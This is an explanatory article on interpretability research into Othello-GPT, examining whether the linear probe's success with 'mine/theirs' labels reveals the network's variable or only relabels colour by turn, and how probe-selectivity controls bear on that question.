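# Mine versus theirs in Othello-GPT: when a re-chosen probe target reveals a network's variable and when it only relabels the data

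## Othello-GPT and the two ways of labelling its board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether a network given only lists of moves would learn to track the board. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have returned to it ever since, partly because anyone can replay the moves and compare the actual board with what the network's activations contain.

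Li and colleagues tried to read from those activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or none. The simplest kind of classifier did badly, but a more flexible kind did well. Five months later, in March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, tried to read whether each disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. This time the simplest kind also did well. He may have found the variable that the network uses, or he may have made the problem easy by relabelling the discs.

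### The game

Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and black moves first. On each turn, a player puts a disc of their own colour on an empty square so that it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal. Under the rules in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a player who cannot trap anything skips the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. A game lasts at most 60 moves because 60 squares are empty at the start.

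Discs never leave the board, so the occupied squares are easy to find from a list of moves. They are the central four plus every square on the list. Ownership is much harder to work out, since a disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. The obvious way to find a disc's current colour is to replay every capture in order.

In most positions, but not all, you can work out whose turn it is by counting moves. Black makes the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones until someone has to pass. If black has to pass, white moves twice in a row, and black then makes the even-numbered moves until someone passes again.

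### The network

Othello-GPT receives each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, which excludes the four central squares. Nothing in the input indicates a disc's colour or whose turn it is. Nanda lists a 61st token, which he describes as standing for a pass, but he dropped the games with passes from his own analysis.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides played random legal moves. They also trained a version on human championship games, but the later work on mine and theirs uses the random-game version. Random play has no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability. The trained network's top choice is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of particular games does not explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of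 the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The network has 8 layers, with 8 attention heads in each, and about 25 million adjustable numbers. At every position in the list of moves it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. This vector starts out with information about the latest move and its place in the list. Each layer then adds to it in two steps:

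after attention = x + (sum of the outputs of the 8 attention heads)

next x = after attention + (output of the MLP)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, then processes the updated vector at its own position. After the eighth layer, a final weighted sum turns the vector into a score for each square. The stream carries over from one layer to the next, so a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote.

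### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on games outside its training data, the activations contain information about that quantity in a form the probe can extract.

The form matters a good deal here. A linear probe takes only weighted sums of the activations. For each square of the board it computes three of them, one per possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the three into probabilities:

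linear probe: softmax(Wx)

The matrix W holds the weights, and training consists of finding good ones. The nonlinear probe in the Othello work has a hidden layer:

nonlinear probe: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe do more than take a weighted sum of the activations. For example, if the right answer depends on whether two signs in the activations agree, a probe with a hidden layer can compute it, but no single weighted sum of the two signs can.

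This extra power is also a reason to be suspicious of the probe's success. Nanda notes that, in the extreme case, a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the whole board itself, so we would learn very little about the network from its success. A linear probe can do much less computation of its own, so researchers tend to give its successes more weight.

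### 2022: black and white

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong on about 47% of squares.

The linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares after the third layer, where they did best, and on 23.1% after the eighth, where they did worst. On an untrained network with random weights, linear probes were wrong on 26.7 to 28.9% of squares. Training the network therefore reduced the probes' error by roughly five to seven points, which is not much for a network that almost never picks an illegal move.

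The nonlinear probes did far better, with an error of 11.3% after the first layer that fell to 1.7% after the seventh and rose to 4.6% after the eighth. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation appears to be nonlinear in an essential way. To support the first claim, they edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves then mostly fitted the new board.

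The random network is a good check on whether the nonlinear probe was working out the board itself. Nonlinear probes on that network were still wrong on 25.4 to 26.4% of squares, hardly better than the linear ones, so a hidden layer cannot replay the captures unaided. This shows that the trained network does most of the computation. The control does not rule out that the probe adds a short final step, because a probe that relied on the network to work out who owns each disc would also fail on a random network, which has not done this.

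### 2023: mine and theirs

Many interpretability researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store the features they compute as directions in activation space, which a weighted sum can read. The result mattered beyond Othello because a board that only a nonlinear probe could read looked like a counterexample. Nanda says that before he began, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 work, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

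Nanda began by testing single neurons, without a new label in mind. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, so that one square was a legal next move in the original version but illegal in the changed one. He then ran the network on the changed version while copying in activations from the original, one neuron at a time, and measured how much of the difference in that square's score each neuron restored. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference on its own.

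From about 3,000 positions in 50 games, he picked the 30 in which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on the square he calls D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a single game the neuron tended to fire on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. When he flipped the colours on alternate moves before averaging the boards, all 30 positions matched on both squares. He saw the same thing in a few other neurons. In his notes from the time, he guessed, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

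To test it quickly, he trained one linear probe on the odd moves and another on the even moves, using the residual stream after layer 6 and leaving out the first and last five moves of each game. Accuracy was close to perfect. These probes were still predicting black, white and empty. When black is to move in every training position, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs, so the choice of label matters only when a single probe has to handle both black-to-move and white-to-move positions.

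Nanda also guessed that the nonlinear probe behind the 2022 result had found two simpler features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and computed their exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of them holds.

Later in 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, ran the systematic comparison. They trained one linear probe per layer on odd and even moves together, with mine, theirs and empty as the possible answers, and tested it on 1,000 games that they had held back. Their table gives these accuracies, in per cent:

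| Residual stream at | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

For comparison, Nanda and colleagues get 61.8% accuracy without using the network, by guessing the most common content of each square at each move number. They also list 34 to 37% for a linear probe on an untrained network. Those figures are probably error rates, because always answering "empty" would score higher than 37% accuracy.

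### A row that does not line up

The 90.9% in the first row is far too high for x⁰, which Nanda and colleagues define as the start of the residual stream, before any layer has run. At that point the vector contains very little information beyond the latest move. Their probe there distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with only 76.8% accuracy, yet a probe that correctly sorts squares into mine, theirs and empty 90.9% of the time must separate empty from occupied at least that often. The two colour figures, 62.2% and 63.4%, are what one would expect from a vector with so little information.

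Judging by other groups' measurements, the last column of the table most likely starts after the first layer, at 90.9%, while the two colour columns start before that layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and fitted linear probes to layers 1 to 8. Their accuracies for mine and theirs are 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%, each within a tenth of a point of the corresponding entry in the last column. Their linear colour probe already reaches 75.7% at layer 1, well above the 62.2% in the table. The error rates that Li and colleagues give for nonlinear colour probes correspond to accuracies of 88.7, 92.5 and 95.2% after the first three layers, which roughly match the nonlinear column from x¹ onward.

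If that is right, the fair comparison after the first layer is between 74.8% for the linear colour probe, 88.6% for the nonlinear colour probe and 90.9% for the linear probe of mine and theirs. The mine and theirs probe keeps a large lead over the linear colour probe at every layer, about 24 or 25 points from the fifth layer on. Its lead over the nonlinear probe is 27.5 points at x⁰ and 6.2 at x¹ if the table is read straight across the rows. Lining up the columns reduces that lead to 2.3 points after the first layer and at most 1.5 after that.

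So a linear probe with the new label recovers about as much of the board as a nonlinear probe did with the old one, or slightly more. One would expect this if both probes used the same information and the nonlinear one had to perform an extra step. None of these scores shows how much of the board one could predict without working out any captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since re-run both probes against that baseline.

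### Which player is "mine"

Accounts of this work do not always make clear whose discs are "mine". Nanda and colleagues count black as mine on odd timesteps. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, give the same rule, explaining that black is to play on odd timesteps, so "mine" means the player about to move. But if timesteps are numbered from one by the last move the network has read, black has just played on the odd ones, and the same rule makes "mine" the player who has just moved. Hazineh and colleagues use "my" for the colour to play. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that assigns freshly captured discs to "theirs". This fits Hazineh and colleagues' usage, since those discs belong to the player who has just moved. Nanda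 at first wrote +1 for "theirs" and only later saw that he needed a convention.

The following definitions fix one:

- The *target*, or label, is the quantity that a researcher trains a probe to predict. The *labelling function* is the rule that computes it from the state of the world, here the board and whose turn it is. The *readout function* is the rule, such as a linear probe, that computes it from the activations.
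- The *colour label* of a square, written c, is +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square.
- The *side label*, written m, is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose move the network is predicting ("mine"), −1 for a disc of the opponent ("theirs") and 0 for an empty square.
- The *turn sign*, written p, is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

Swapping the names "mine" and "theirs" throughout, so that "mine" means the player who just moved, changes no result. Because the swap is the same in every position, the probe for the new labels is the old probe with two of its outputs exchanged, and it is right on exactly the same squares. Changing from colour labels to side labels also exchanges two names, but only in positions where white is to move, so no fixed rearrangement of a probe's outputs can convert one labelling to the other.

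The researcher creates the side label by combining the colour label with whose turn it is, before training the probe. The nonlinear probe may previously have had to compute this combination itself. If so, the linear probe succeeds partly because the researcher computed it in advance.

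## How the side label is built from colour and turn

A black disc belongs to the player to move if black is to move, and to the opponent if white is. For a white disc it is the other way round. The side label m is therefore the product of the colour label c and the turn sign p:

m = c·p

When Nanda flipped the colours on alternate moves, he did it in just this way, multiplying the board by a list of alternating 1s and −1s. (Alternating signs match p only while nobody passes.)

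The product also works in reverse. Whoever is to move, p² = 1, so multiplying both sides by p gives

c = m·p

For an occupied square, side is colour times turn and colour is also side times turn, so any two of the three signs determine the third. We therefore cannot tell from the algebra alone which label a network would compute first.

An occupied square has four possible cases:

| Disc | To move | c | p | m |
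|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
| white | black | −1 | +1 | −1 (theirs) |
| white | white | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

The disc is "theirs" when exactly one of the statements "the disc is white" and "white is to move" is true. The side label is therefore an exclusive or, the standard example of a function that no weighted sum can compute. Suppose that some sum a·c + b·p + d were positive for "mine" and negative for "theirs". The two "mine" rows would require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding them gives d > 0. The two "theirs" rows would require a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, and adding those gives d < 0, a contradiction. Exchanging c and m in the argument shows that no weighted sum of side and turn gives colour either.

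### A colour probe trained on both turns

Now suppose that a network stores side and turn, each along its own direction in the activations. For one occupied square, a minimal model is

h = m·v + p·u + noise

Here h is the activation vector with its average subtracted, v is the direction for the side of this square, u is the direction for whose turn it is, and "noise" is everything else in the vector.

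Giving each square a single side code is a reasonable simplification for Othello-GPT. Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and it was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. They then deleted the two directions the probe used (three possible answers have only two independent differences) and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they describe as no better than random. So the network does not seem to contain a second copy of the side label that a linear probe could find.

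The turn direction is more of an assumption. The network receives a vector marking each move's place in the list. Nanda suggests that the average of these vectors over even places, minus the average over odd places, should give a direction for "I am playing white". He offers this as a starting point for further work and does not measure it.

What would a linear probe for colour learn from such activations? Its weights depend on how the label and the activations vary together. Because h has an average of zero, the quantity that matters is E[c·h], where E means the average over the training positions. On an occupied square c·m = p and c·p = m. If the noise is uncorrelated with colour, then

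E[c·h] = E[p]·v + E[m]·u

E[p] = 0 if it is black's turn as often as white's, and E[m] = 0 if the disc is "mine" as often as "theirs". If both hold, the whole expression is zero, and a least-squares probe gives every activation a weight of zero.

The same holds for the softmax probes in the Othello work. Training minimises their cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns a lower probability to the right answer. For a linear probe, any local minimum of this penalty is also a global minimum, and the slope at zero weights is proportional to the average above. A probe that ignores the activations and outputs each colour's overall frequency therefore already has the lowest possible penalty.

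The four cases can be pictured as the corners of a square, with v pointing right and u pointing up. Black discs are at the top right when black is to move and at the bottom left when white is to move. White discs are at the other two corners. The average position is the centre for both colours, so black discs don't lie further out than white discs on average in any direction.

A straight line can still put three of the four corners on the correct side. For example, a probe that outputs "black" only near the top right corner and "white" everywhere else would be right on 75% of discs. But training on balanced data does not lead to this rule, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label at the fourth corner, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

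The noise contains the codes for the other 63 squares, but these do not help the probe, even though neighbouring discs often match. Let m′ be the side label of a neighbour. Then c·m′ = p·(m·m′), so if the two squares match as often on black's turns as on white's, the positive and negative terms cancel. Anything else the network encodes relative to the player to move cancels in the same way if it behaves alike on both turns.

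The probe succeeds, however, if the same player is to move in every training position. When black is always to move, E[p] = 1 and the formula gives v plus a multiple of u. The turn component is then constant and carries no information, so the probe succeeds by reading v. When white is always to move, E[p] = −1 and the probe succeeds by reading −v. Pooling the two sets of positions averages v with −v. Nanda, who found that his own odd-move and even-move probes were nearly negations of each other, calls the pooled case "a pathological example for linear probes".

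### The mirror case

A different network might store colour:

h = c·v + p·u + noise

A linear colour probe now succeeds on both turns together, because E[c·h] contains v with a coefficient of 1. The side probe is the one that fails. Since m·c = p and m·p = c,

E[m·h] = E[p]·v + E[c]·u

which is zero when turns and colours are balanced. Within a single turn the side probe would work, and its sign would reverse on the other turn.

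Researchers who first probed this second network for "mine" and "theirs" would find that linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well, and might conclude that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Someone would then multiply the labels by p, get "black" and "white", and report that the network represents the board linearly after all. The same steps happened with Othello-GPT, but with the two sets of labels exchanged.

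Linear probes can still distinguish the two networks, because multiplying the label by p makes the probe work better on the first network and worse on the second. The researcher chooses the label, but the activations determine whether a linear probe can recover it.

### Checking the model against the measured 75%

If Othello-GPT fits the first model, a pooled colour probe should still identify the empty squares, because whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is. Its predictions of the discs' colours should only be guesses.

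After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. Over moves 1 to 59, the ones the network reads, that averages 30 squares out of 64. Perfect detection of empty squares plus a coin toss on the other 34 gives

30/64 + ½ · 34/64 = 47/64 ≈ 73.4%

This back-of-envelope calculation does not come from any of the papers, but the measured accuracies are close to its result. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both report about 75% after the first layer, and Garg gets 74.5% on 1,000 new games. If the probe identifies every empty square, 75% on the whole board means only about 53% on the occupied squares.

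Li and colleagues' 2022 paper gives two error rates for always answering "empty", 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. The main text is right, because by the same count 30 of 64 squares are empty, so that guess is correct on about 47% of squares and wrong on about 53%.

The estimate is slightly too low, probably because ownership is not quite balanced. Each move adds a disc and captures at least one, so it shifts the disc difference by at least three in favour of the player who made it. If the players alternated and every move shifted the difference by exactly three, the player who had just moved would be 1.5 discs ahead on average. A probe that could read the turn could then give every disc that player's colour and be right on 17.75 of the average 34 discs instead of 17. That would raise the estimate to 74.6%, or to 75.4% with two captures per move. This advantage is the E[m]·u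 term in the formula, which is not quite zero in real games. The other term is smaller still, because in a game without passes white is to move after 30 of the 59 moves and black after 29, so E[p] is −1/59.

Several things are still missing from this calculation:

- The probe will misclassify some empty squares. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first set of attention heads, which is very good but not perfect.
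- Some discs have a predictable colour, especially in the first few moves, when few positions are possible.
- Some games include passes or end early, which changes both the balance of turns and the number of empty squares.

Li and colleagues report higher linear accuracies, with error rates that correspond to 77 to 80%, and it is unclear why their figures differ from the other three sets. On the same assumption about empty squares, their best probe would be right on about 62% of discs, well above the 50% expected from guessing. I would therefore treat the model as a good first approximation that accounts for most of the linear probe's failure but leaves some information about colour unexplained.

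### What the nonlinear probe has to add

A nonlinear probe can recover colour from side and turn with very little machinery. Because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero,

c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

When m and p are both +1, the terms are 2, 0 and −1, which sum to +1, a black disc. When both are −1, the terms are 0, 2 and −1, which again give black. When m and p differ, both ReLU terms are zero and the result is −1, a white disc. On an empty square, m = 0, so one ReLU term is 1 whichever player is to move, and the result is 0.

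The two ReLU terms sum to the absolute value of m + p. The value of m + p is +2 or −2 for black discs, 0 for white discs and ±1 for empty squares, so no single cut-off can separate black from white. Taking the absolute value puts all black discs at 2, and a single cut-off can then separate them from white.

Each square therefore needs two hidden units, or 128 for the board if squares share no units. One unit per square is too few because a single ReLU only flattens part of the scale and cannot give its two ends one value and the middle another. The published formula for the nonlinear probe in the Othello papers has no constant terms, but the probe can still produce the −1 using two more units, shared by all squares, because ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) = 1.

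Nanda guessed that the 2022 probe had learned this conversion, but he did not check. His first idea was to take apart one of the trained nonlinear probes, but he thought it would be a pain and began with the network instead. There seems to be no published analysis of how that probe works internally.

Two results bear on the conjecture indirectly. Li and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy rose as they added hidden units. This fits the conjecture, since a probe with too few units could convert only some of the squares, but it also fits many other computations that need a hidden layer. Garg trained probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. For side, the linear probe reached 98.6% and the nonlinear one 98.5%, so the hidden layer added nothing. For colour, the nonlinear probe reached 89.2%. It has an extra step to learn when the target is colour, and the small training set may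 be why it fell short of the roughly 98% that earlier nonlinear probes achieved.

One could test Nanda's explanation directly by examining the colour probe's weights. If the explanation is right, the hidden units should come in pairs with opposite input weights, and each pair should combine one square's side direction with the turn direction. One could also change only the turn component of the activations and run the probe again. Because c = m·p, the colour probe's answers should switch between black and white on every occupied square, while the linear side probe's answers should stay the same.

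### Two descriptions of the same activations

Substituting m = c·p into the first model gives

h = c·(p·v) + p·u + noise

Colour lies along v on black's turns and along −v on white's turns. The descriptions "side is linear" and "colour is linear within each turn, with opposite signs" therefore imply the same vector for every position, so no probe score can be evidence for one over the other.

The words "with opposite signs" matter. Suppose we know only that colour is linear within each turn, along some direction v₊ when black is to move and some direction v₋ when white is. The two directions could be unrelated. Define

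v = (v₊ − v₋)/2 and w = (v₊ + v₋)/2

and the activations on both turns become

h = m·v + c·w + p·u + noise

This is a side code plus a colour code. If v₋ = −v₊, then w = 0 and only the side code remains. If v₋ = v₊, then v = 0 and only the colour code remains. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the network has both codes at equal strength, and pooled linear probes for colour and for side can both succeed.

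The poor result of the linear colour probe in 2022 is therefore useful evidence about the network, because a strong colour code w would have let that probe succeed, whatever else the activations contained. The deletion experiment by Singh and colleagues could not have ruled out such a code, since they retrained their probe on the side label, and a pooled side probe cannot read w. Both the colour probe's failure and the side probe's success are needed to show that Othello-GPT's linear code is mostly for side.

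Going further requires asking how the network produces and uses the code. It might compute colours first and then multiply them by the turn, or it might compute side without computing colour. Later layers might read v the same way on every move, or they might combine it with the turn to recover colour. Passes offer another way to distinguish the possibilities because, as Garg notes, the input does not mark them. After a pass, the sign of the colour direction could follow either the player to move or the parity of the move number.

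## When a choice of label makes a linear result empty

Every network has some target that a linear probe can predict perfectly. For example, we could call a position "blue" whenever the 200th of the 512 numbers in Othello-GPT's residual stream after layer 5 is above zero. A linear probe that puts all its weight on that number will classify every position correctly, including positions from new games, because their labels come from the same number. This would work just as well on a network with random weights, so the perfect score isn't evidence about what Othello-GPT has learned.

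Requiring the target to be a fact about the game doesn't help either. The activations depend only on the list of moves, so the moves also determine whether a position is blue, even though nobody could state that fact without running the network.

The worry about "mine" and "theirs" is that the side label may be a more respectable version of "blue". As an argument, it goes like this:

1. For any network, one can find a target that a linear probe reads perfectly.
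2. If researchers may pick any target at all, even after looking at the activations, then their finding a target that a linear probe can read is no evidence about the network.
3. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT with the colour label, and a researcher who had looked at the activations then picked the side label.

C: Therefore, the linear probe's success with the side label is no evidence about Othello-GPT.

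The premises are all true, including that Nanda got the idea from the activations, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 3 doesn't mean that he could have picked any target. He multiplied the old label by whose turn it was. To reach the conclusion, one would have to show that the labels available to him were so varied that one of them was bound to work, whatever the network was doing.

### Two routes from the game to the label

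*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that probing requires researchers to supply a labelling function, and that it can only find concepts they were already looking for. It does not say which labelling functions should count. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose an answer in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. All three had worked on the 2022 Othello paper, and they wanted a definition of "world model" that experiments could test.

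They begin with a world, W. An observation function α turns the world into data, X, and the network turns the data into an output, Y. They cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the data into activations, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into the output. They then add a model space, M, which holds a simplified description of the world, and two functions that lead to it. The labelling function φ₁ goes there straight from the world, and the readout function g goes there from the activations. Their paper does not apply the scheme to the side label, but it is easy to do:

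| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT with the side label |
|---|---|---|
| W | world | a game of Othello so far |
| α | observation function | writing down the moves |
| X | data | the list of moves |
| f₁ | first part of the network | everything up to the layer with the probe |
| Z | activations | the residual stream at that layer |
| f₂ | rest of the network | the remaining layers |
| Y | output | a score for each possible next move |
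| M | model space | mine, theirs or empty for each of the 64 squares |
| φ₁ | labelling function | replay the game, then multiply each colour by the turn sign |
| g | readout function | the linear probe |

(W has to be the whole game so far, because different lists of moves can lead to the same position.)

The activations contain a world model if both routes from W to M give the same answer:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

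The right-hand side is the result of writing down the moves, running the first part of the network on them, and then applying the probe. Since no real network is perfect, the equation only needs to hold to a good approximation.

"Blue" meets this definition as it stands. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that one could choose any readout function and define φ₁ as the right-hand side, so that the two routes agree automatically. They therefore require φ₁ to come from a class of "simple" functions that the researcher specifies in advance.

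They restrict the readout function g too, for a different reason. If g is extremely complex, agreement between the two routes shows only that the data contained enough information to work out M and that the network preserved that information. Their examples of simple readouts include linear functions, the value of a single neuron, and networks with a limited number of neurons. Nanda had the same worry about powerful probes.

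If we restrict only one of the two functions, complexity can move into the other. Something similar may have happened on a small scale with Othello-GPT. If Nanda was right about what the 2022 probe had learned, the switch to side labels moved a multiplication by the turn sign from g into φ₁ without changing the equation the two functions satisfy.

### What counts as a simple label

A simple readout is easier to define than a simple label, because a readout acts on lists of numbers and a label can describe any kind of world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that when the world is mathematically precise, as in modular addition, we can use standard classes of simple functions. For other worlds they suggest functions that a person can reasonably understand, and admit that this class is vague. Some familiar labels, such as "is grammatical", are hard to formalise, and in practice human labellers often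 assign the labels instead of an explicit function.

Othello's mathematical precision does not settle much here. On any sensible reading of "simple", the colour label and the side label both qualify, since one can explain either in a sentence, and "blue" clearly does not. The side label therefore passes, but the definition only sorts labels into simple and not simple, so it has no penalty for choosing a slightly more complex label after a simpler one has failed.

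Simplicity alone does not make a label informative. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a label that is always zero, which a probe predicts without error although it carries no information. A second label shares about 1.66 bits with the input but is much harder for a probe to predict. A target can therefore be made easier to predict by removing information from it. Multiplying the colours by the turn sign removes no information, because multiplying by it again restores them.

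### "Learned" and the other conditions

A linear probe may recover a simple label from a network that did nothing to compute it, because the label was already a linear function of the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function gets the same result directly from the data. For a linear probe, this means that no linear function of the data can match the probe's result.

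They give two examples of how easily this can go wrong. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear directions for things like gender or the relation between countries and capitals, so we may learn little about a language model by finding such directions inside it. The other example is Takens's theorem, which shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive values of a single measurement are enough to reconstruct the shape of an n-dimensional system that changes over time. A network trained on such measurements could seem to have discovered the full system when its input already contained the reconstruction.

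To apply the condition to Othello, we can write the move list as 59 × 60 = 3,540 numbers, each 1 if a given move went to a given square and 0 otherwise. If nobody passed, a weighted sum of these numbers can show who placed the disc on a square, by adding 1 for an odd-numbered move there and subtracting 1 for an even-numbered one. But it cannot show whether that player is now to move, because that is an exclusive or of who placed the disc and whose turn it is. It cannot work out captures either. The network therefore could not have copied its linear code for side from its input.

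However, the "learned" condition does not rule out "blue"; only the restriction on the labelling function does. A network's activations are a complicated function of its input, so in general no weighted sum of the move list will match an arbitrary number in the residual stream. "Blue" would therefore count as learned even in a network with random weights.

The paper's other conditions concern the network's output. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from that output, which rules out models that the training task simply forced to appear. The side label seems to meet this condition for at least some squares. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) distinguishes discs that would change the set of legal moves if flipped from discs that would not. Who owns a disc of the second kind cannot be determined from even a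 perfect list of legal moves.

A world model is "causally complete" if it determines the output by itself. The side labels of all 64 squares determine the legal moves, but the colour labels do so only if we also know whose turn it is. Because completeness is a demanding condition, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also define a weaker "causal" condition, in which the world model only has to predict some aspect of the output. Their example is a neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews. The network wrote positive text when the neuron was held at one value and negative text when it was held at another. A "local" world model works only for some states of the world, and they expect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

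These conditions would rule out some versions of "blue", because an arbitrary number may have no effect on the output. If the number did affect the output, we would know that the network used it, but not what it meant.

The paper discusses approximation and editing in Othello, but not the choice between colour and side. It mentions that the Othello network also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", so its world model explains only part of what it does. It also discusses why the 2022 experiments edited the activations at several layers. Those edits changed only the vector at the latest move, so later layers could still get information about the real board from earlier moves. Repeating the edit at successive layers worked better than making it once.

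### Charging for the probe

Researchers worried about overly powerful probes well before the Othello work. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these tags a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

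A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer therefore barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the two probes' mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suggest that it had picked up "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately from ELMo and combined them. Nanda guesses that the 2022 Othello probe also combined separate features, though in Othello the combination would give the right answer.

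Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that covers accuracy and effort together. Alice has the activations and the labels. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but then Bob needs the probe as well:

total cost = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe's predictions

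The number of bits needed to send the labels is the sum of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to each correct label. There are two ways to account for the bits needed to describe the probe. One counts the bits needed to encode its weights. In the other, Alice sends a small batch of labels, she and the receiver train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. A pattern that a probe can learn from few examples then takes few bits to send.

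They tried this on the bottom layer of ELMo, where accuracy was misleadingly higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). By the first method, the real tags took 163 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 267. The probe could reproduce the random tags, but only with a much larger set of weights.

Both measures are still used, though both are open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task with a method that its other tests suggested could learn very little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe's own learning, since the activations may make each word easy to recognise.

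Neither measure takes into account how the label was chosen. Suppose we tag words in the same way as "blue", by taking 45 arbitrary weighted sums of the activations and giving each word the tag with the largest sum. A linear probe would get 100%, and its selectivity against the same control would be 28.8 points, which is better than for real parts of speech. Alice's message would also be short, since she would only have to send Bob the weights. Bob doesn't need to know what the tags mean or where they came from, so their origin doesn't affect the message's length.

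The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. In a sense this is true even of the arbitrary tags, but we knew before training the probe that the activations encode them.

For parts of speech, the omission did little harm. The tags came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text from 1993, so nobody could have fitted them to a model from 2018. Similarly, colour was the obvious way to describe an Othello board before anyone had trained a network on the game. Side was an equally ordinary way to describe it, but Nanda adopted it only after colour had failed. Garg recommends choosing the target and its baselines from the scientific question, independently of the probe scores. This is good advice, but it would have prevented Nanda from following up what he saw in the neurons.

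One can adapt control tasks to test whether the freedom to choose the label explains a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives every position in a chain of reasoning one fixed random label. For Othello, one could draw a random sign for every combination of square and move number, multiply the colours by those signs, and train linear probes on the result. If these probes did about as well as the probes for side, the result for side would not be impressive. If Othello-GPT stores side along one direction per square, I roughly estimate that the random-sign probes should get only about 55 to 60% of the discs right, because a single direction can match a random pattern of signs only slightly more than half the time.

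### The same problem with interventions

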